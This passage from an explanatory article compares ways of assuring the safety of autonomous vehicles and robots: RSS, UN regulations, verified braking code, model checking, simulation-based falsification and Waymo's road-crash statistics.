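Hasuo replies that zero accidents is an unrealistic aim while people drive, but that clear rules at least settle who is liable. Manufacturers don't currently know which accidents they will have to pay for, and this may keep them from offering automated cars at all. Rule 5 also requires a car to avoid accidents where it can, even when someone else's mistake would be to blame.

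These are good arguments for RSS as a rule about liability, but they don't show that a fleet which obeys it will injure few people. Two fleets could both be free of blame even if only one slows down near children. Somebody still has to count the injuries, as with collisions in which a driverless car was stationary. RSS also formalizes only one interpretation of the duty of care, and a court may reject that interpretation.

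### Standards and law

The standard IEEE 2846-2022 lists assumptions about how other road users behave, such as braking ahead or drifting sideways, that developers of safety models must at least consider in given situations. It doesn't prescribe one set of values for them. Hasuo mentions the work on this standard as a notable case of people advocating RSS.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, does contain numbers. When another car cuts in, the system must avoid a crash if the time to collision is longer than

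v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v_rel is the closing speed of the two cars. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² and the second for the delay before braking. At a closing speed of 6 m/s, the limit is 0.85 seconds. If the other car cuts in with less time than that before a collision, the regulation doesn't require the system to prevent the crash, much as RSS assigns blame to a car that cuts in recklessly. The regulation's original version required a gap of 20.8 m at 50 km/h, far more than the 6.1 m in the example.

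The newest UN rules, which cover fully driverless vehicles, are instead built around a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The UN's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as their starting date. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft rules by the law firm Sidley, points out that the draft doesn't set a single performance threshold. According to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, have their safety management audited, carry out credible tests, and monitor and report how the vehicles perform in use.

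Countries can add detail. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory standards with more specific technical requirements.

A manufacturer could include an RSS proof in its safety case, but would also have to justify the parameters and show that the sensors work. "No unreasonable risk" is a broader test than "not to blame", so the manufacturer would still have to consider the risk to the pedestrian at the red light. The duty to monitor vehicles in use could help it justify the parameters. If its fleet recorded how hard the cars ahead braked, the manufacturer could soon tell whether 8 m/s² was a sensible limit.

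## What do code proofs, simulation and road testing show that these proofs do not?

A code proof shows that a program calculates what its specification requires, and a search through simulations can find dangerous situations that nobody thought of. Road testing includes the real sensors, brakes and people. In 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same areas. But that record is too short to compare fatal crash rates, and it doesn't automatically apply to new software, new cities or other companies.

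### A verified program for braking

A dL proof can't detect a mistake in the program that runs on the vehicle. Suppose a programmer writes the braking distance in C as `s*s/2*b` instead of `s*s/(2*b)`. C evaluates multiplication and division from left to right, so the program multiplies by b where it should divide. The indoor robot brakes at 1 m/s², and for b = 1 both versions give the same result, so every test with that robot passes. If an operator then enters b = 0.5 for a wet floor, the program calculates a braking distance of 0.25 m at 1 m/s, but the robot needs 1 m to stop.

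Täubig, Frese and colleagues (2012), in *Guaranteeing Functional Safety*, ruled out such mistakes in most of a C program for driverless factory vehicles. The program calculates a safety zone, which contains the whole area that the vehicle could touch while it brakes to a stop. A laser scanner watches the zone, and the vehicle brakes if anything is inside it. (This is the program that Mitsch and colleagues describe as an implementation of the dynamic window algorithm. It doesn't choose a path, though, and Täubig and colleagues discuss that algorithm only as related work.)

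The calculation has two steps. In the first, the user measures how far the vehicle travels when it brakes from top speed, and perhaps from some lower speeds, and the program estimates other braking distances by drawing straight lines between the results. With ordinary brakes, the true distance grows with the square of the speed, so the lines overestimate it, which is safer than underestimating it. If the indoor robot's only measurement is 2 m at 2 m/s, the program assumes 1 m at 1 m/s, twice the true distance. In simulations of straight driving, the zone was 39% too large with one measurement, 12% with two and 1% with nine.

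For a turning vehicle, the program uses a straight-line speed with at least as much kinetic energy:

√(v² + D²ω²)

Here v is the forward speed, ω is the turn rate, and D is the distance from the vehicle's reference point to its farthest corner. The user therefore never has to measure braking in a curve.

In the second step, the program traces the arc of each corner of the vehicle and encloses all the arcs in an outline shaped like a rubber band stretched around them. Because speed sensors are inexact, it does this for the four extreme combinations of braking distance and turning angle, then adds a small margin.

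### Proof, paper and tests

The team verified 29 of the program's 39 functions in the theorem prover Isabelle. The specification for the second step is close to the safety property itself. It requires that the whole vehicle stay inside the zone while braking along the given arc.

For the first step, the Isabelle proof shows only that the code evaluates the braking formula correctly. The team derived the formula on paper from assumptions about physics, including that the vehicle keeps its steering angle while it brakes and that the brakes work equally well at all times and places. A wet patch would violate the second assumption.

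The proof also treats the computer's numbers as exact. The team tested for rounding errors and overflow, and enlarged the zone by 1 mm per metre to allow for rounding. VeriPhy's proofs, by contrast, cover rounding. The main function, which calls all the others, has no formal proof either. The project was running out of time, and the certification authority agreed to tests instead.

The certification authority, TÜV Süd Rail, confirmed that the software's development met the IEC 61508 standard at safety integrity level 3. Factory vehicles typically need only level 2. The certificate covers the software but not its installation in a vehicle, so the vehicle's builder still has to show that the scanner, compiler and brakes work as assumed.

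The work took about 30 person-months for 2,804 lines of program code, not counting time spent building the verification tools. Täubig and colleagues asked experienced project managers how much effort conventional development would have taken. Two replied, estimating 12 and 87 person-months. The effort spent on the proof may therefore have been reasonable, but two estimates so far apart can't establish that.

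The dL proofs cover a whole drive among moving obstacles but do not verify any C code. Täubig and colleagues did verify real code, though only for a single braking manoeuvre and on the assumption that obstacles are stationary. They note that this assumption is normal in industry, where people are expected not to step deliberately in front of a vehicle.

### Model checking

A model checker automatically searches all runs of a simplified model. The model usually has a finite number of states, for example by dividing the road into cells and time into steps. Timed models add clocks, so engineers can check requirements such as "the controller reacts within 0.05 seconds". If a requirement fails, the checker returns a run that violates it.

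Tulcan and colleagues apply this to motorway driving. In their logic, one can write

□ @SV ¬Front POV

The sign □ means "always", @SV moves the viewpoint to our own vehicle, and "Front POV" means the other vehicle is in the next cell ahead. The formula therefore requires that the other vehicle never be directly in front of ours.

The difficulty is the number of possible runs. On a road of 5 by 3 cells, two cars have 15 × 15 = 225 possible arrangements, including collisions. A run of five moments therefore has 225⁵, or about 577 billion, conceivable sequences. Most are impossible because cars can't jump across the road. If each car has three possible moves at each of the four steps, at most 225 × 9⁴, or about 1.5 million, sequences remain. Tulcan and colleagues used such restrictions in two of their algorithms and found that the time saved over a plain search grew exponentially. They recommend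 the algorithms for work done in advance, such as generating test cases.

Model checking is the most common formal method in research on autonomous robots. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 and counted 130 uses of model checking, 24 of runtime verification and 18 of theorem proving. Only 12 papers described the robot with differential equations, as the dL proofs do, while 117 used states and transitions. Most of this research therefore concerns a robot's decisions more than its exact motion. About 17% of the papers combined several methods, up from 13% in a 2019 survey. These are counts of research papers, so they don't show which methods companies use.

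### Searching for a crash in simulation

Falsification searches for a simulated run that violates a requirement. Each run gets a score, such as the smallest gap between two cars. The search varies the starting conditions, keeps the changes that lower the score, and stops when the cars collide or time runs out.

Suppose an engineer applies the RSS following-distance formula to a rear car with stronger brakes than the front car, a case the formula doesn't allow. The rear car drives at 20 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s², the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and both start braking at the same time. The engineer adds a safety margin of 1 m to the formula's distance.

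| Front car's speed (m/s) | Starting gap (m) | Smallest gap during the run (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 10.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 5.9 | collision |

A search that starts at 8 m/s finds that a faster front car lowers the score, and soon reaches the collision. But the smallest gap is exactly 1 m at every speed below 8 m/s, so the results of a search that starts at 5 m/s don't show whether to raise or lower the speed. The search might stop there and report no problem.

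Falsification needs no formula for the controller, so it also works for neural networks and other software too complicated to verify. But failing to find a collision does not prove that none can happen. Mitsch and colleagues mention a falsification method that combines model checking with motion planning, and say that such techniques can increase trust in a model but are not designed to prove anything about it. Simulation may also produce a collision that could not happen on a real road, or miss one that could.

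### From the simulator to the field

Outdoor trials can reveal problems that a simulator leaves out. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, put an online reachability check on small drones. Each drone calculates a box that contains every position it could reach in the next four seconds and radios it to the others. If two boxes overlap, the drones take evasive action.

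Their first program was too slow for the drones' small computers, and the radios were too unreliable for one central computer to do the checking. In the final version, a check took about half a second, most of it spent sending the boxes. Eight drones flew at a time in the swarm flights, and none collided. Such trials are rare. Only 8% of the 330 recent papers on robot swarms that Phillips and colleagues surveyed included any outdoor experiment.

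### How many miles are enough?

If crashes of some kind happen at an average rate of r per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is

e^(−rn)

This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so n miles without such a crash give 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this argument well known in 2016. Drivers in the United States then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before anyone could say with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

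Minor crashes are much more common, so road testing can support conclusions about them much sooner. Human drivers have roughly four police-reported crashes per million miles in the cities where Waymo operates. At that rate, about 750,000 miles without a crash would be enough.

### Waymo's crash record

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most detailed independent comparison, by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. It could include only Waymo because other companies publish little or no mileage data.

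The main difficulty was deciding what counts as a crash. Until 2025, companies had to report almost any contact to the regulator NHTSA, while human drivers report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%, and counted both. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, leaving out motorways.

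| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The overall result, based on 64 crashes, is unlikely to be due to chance, and its 95% confidence interval is 60% to 75% fewer crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, a rate 91% lower than human drivers'. Crashes with an injury were 81% less frequent.

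In September 2026 Waymo reported 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (roughly 185 instead of 1,026) and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers, and 90% fewer than against drivers of the newest cars.

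### Objections to the comparison

The injury figures partly reflect empty cars. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody on board. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined driverless crashes from all companies and found that somebody was injured in 28% of the more serious ones, compared with 66% for human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the difference. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public, but it doesn't show that the car drives better.

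Waymo's cars and the human drivers may also have used different roads. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues had no data on mileage by speed limit, so they couldn't correct for this. Quartz (2026) reports a related criticism from analysts, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

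The companies write the crash descriptions themselves, and their wording can mislead. Jang used a language model to sort the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Towing is also a poor measure of damage, because companies tow a car that can't resume driving even if it is hardly damaged.

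None of these objections seems large enough to explain a 68% difference in all crashes, since an empty car can crash as easily as a full one. The evidence on fatal crashes is weaker. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, but human drivers in the same areas were involved in only about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the expected number in 50 million miles is 1.1, and the chance of having none is one in three.

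### New software and new cities

Road data include crashes caused by faults that no proof covers, such as a detector that overlooks people in dark clothing or a brake part that wears out early. These crashes appear in the statistics even if nobody had thought of the cause. That is a great advantage over the dL theorems, which don't apply when the software misses a pedestrian.

But the statistics describe only the cars that drove those miles. Waymo's fleet covered about 50 million miles from April through June 2026, or 17 million a month. If the company ran new software for a month, one would expect about 11 injury crashes at the old rate, so a doubling would probably be noticeable. A month without a fatal crash would show only that the fatal crash rate is below 18 per 100 million miles, which is eight times the human rate.

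A new software version usually shares most of its code with the old one, so the miles driven with the old version are still some evidence that the new one is safe. Nobody can calculate how strong that evidence is, because a small change can introduce a serious fault. A safety theorem backed by a runtime monitor doesn't have this problem, because the monitor checks the new planner's decisions too.

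Moving to a new city raises the same problem. The city may have snow, trams or different driving habits, and data from other cities can't show how well the car will drive in those conditions. Waymo's advantage was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, though part of the difference may be due to reporting, because Arizona requires a police report for less damage than California does. The two crashes in Austin were too few to support a conclusion.

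### The methods compared

| Method | What it covers | What it assumes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| dL proof | Every run of a model, for all permitted values of speed, braking and reaction time | The vehicle and obstacles stay within the model's limits. | Programming errors and undetected obstacles |
| Runtime monitor | Each decision of the real software, and measurable departures from the model | The sensor data are correct and the fail-safe action works. | Undetected obstacles, and departures that leave no time to brake |
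| Online reachability check | Each plan in the present scene, with its lanes and traffic rules | Others stay within the predicted areas, usually by obeying the law. | Unexpected violations of the law, and errors in the checking program |
| Barrier function | Each command, with the smallest necessary correction | The vehicle model is accurate and the brakes can always satisfy the condition. | In its basic form, delays between commands and disturbances |
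| RSS | Safe distances and responses in ordinary traffic | The chosen limits on braking and reaction time hold, and the car detects others correctly. | Harm for which the car is not responsible under the rules |
| Code proof | Every input that the specification allows | The specification is right, and the compiler and hardware work. | Wrong physics, and often rounding |
| Model checking | Every run of a simplified model | Cells, steps or clocks represent the traffic well enough. | Details that the simplification removes, such as exact braking distances |
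| Falsification | The complete software in simulation, including neural networks | The simulator is realistic. | Violations that the search doesn't reach |
| Road data | The complete vehicle in real traffic, including unknown faults | Crash reports are complete, and future driving resembles past driving. | Very rare crashes, and the effects of new software or a new city |
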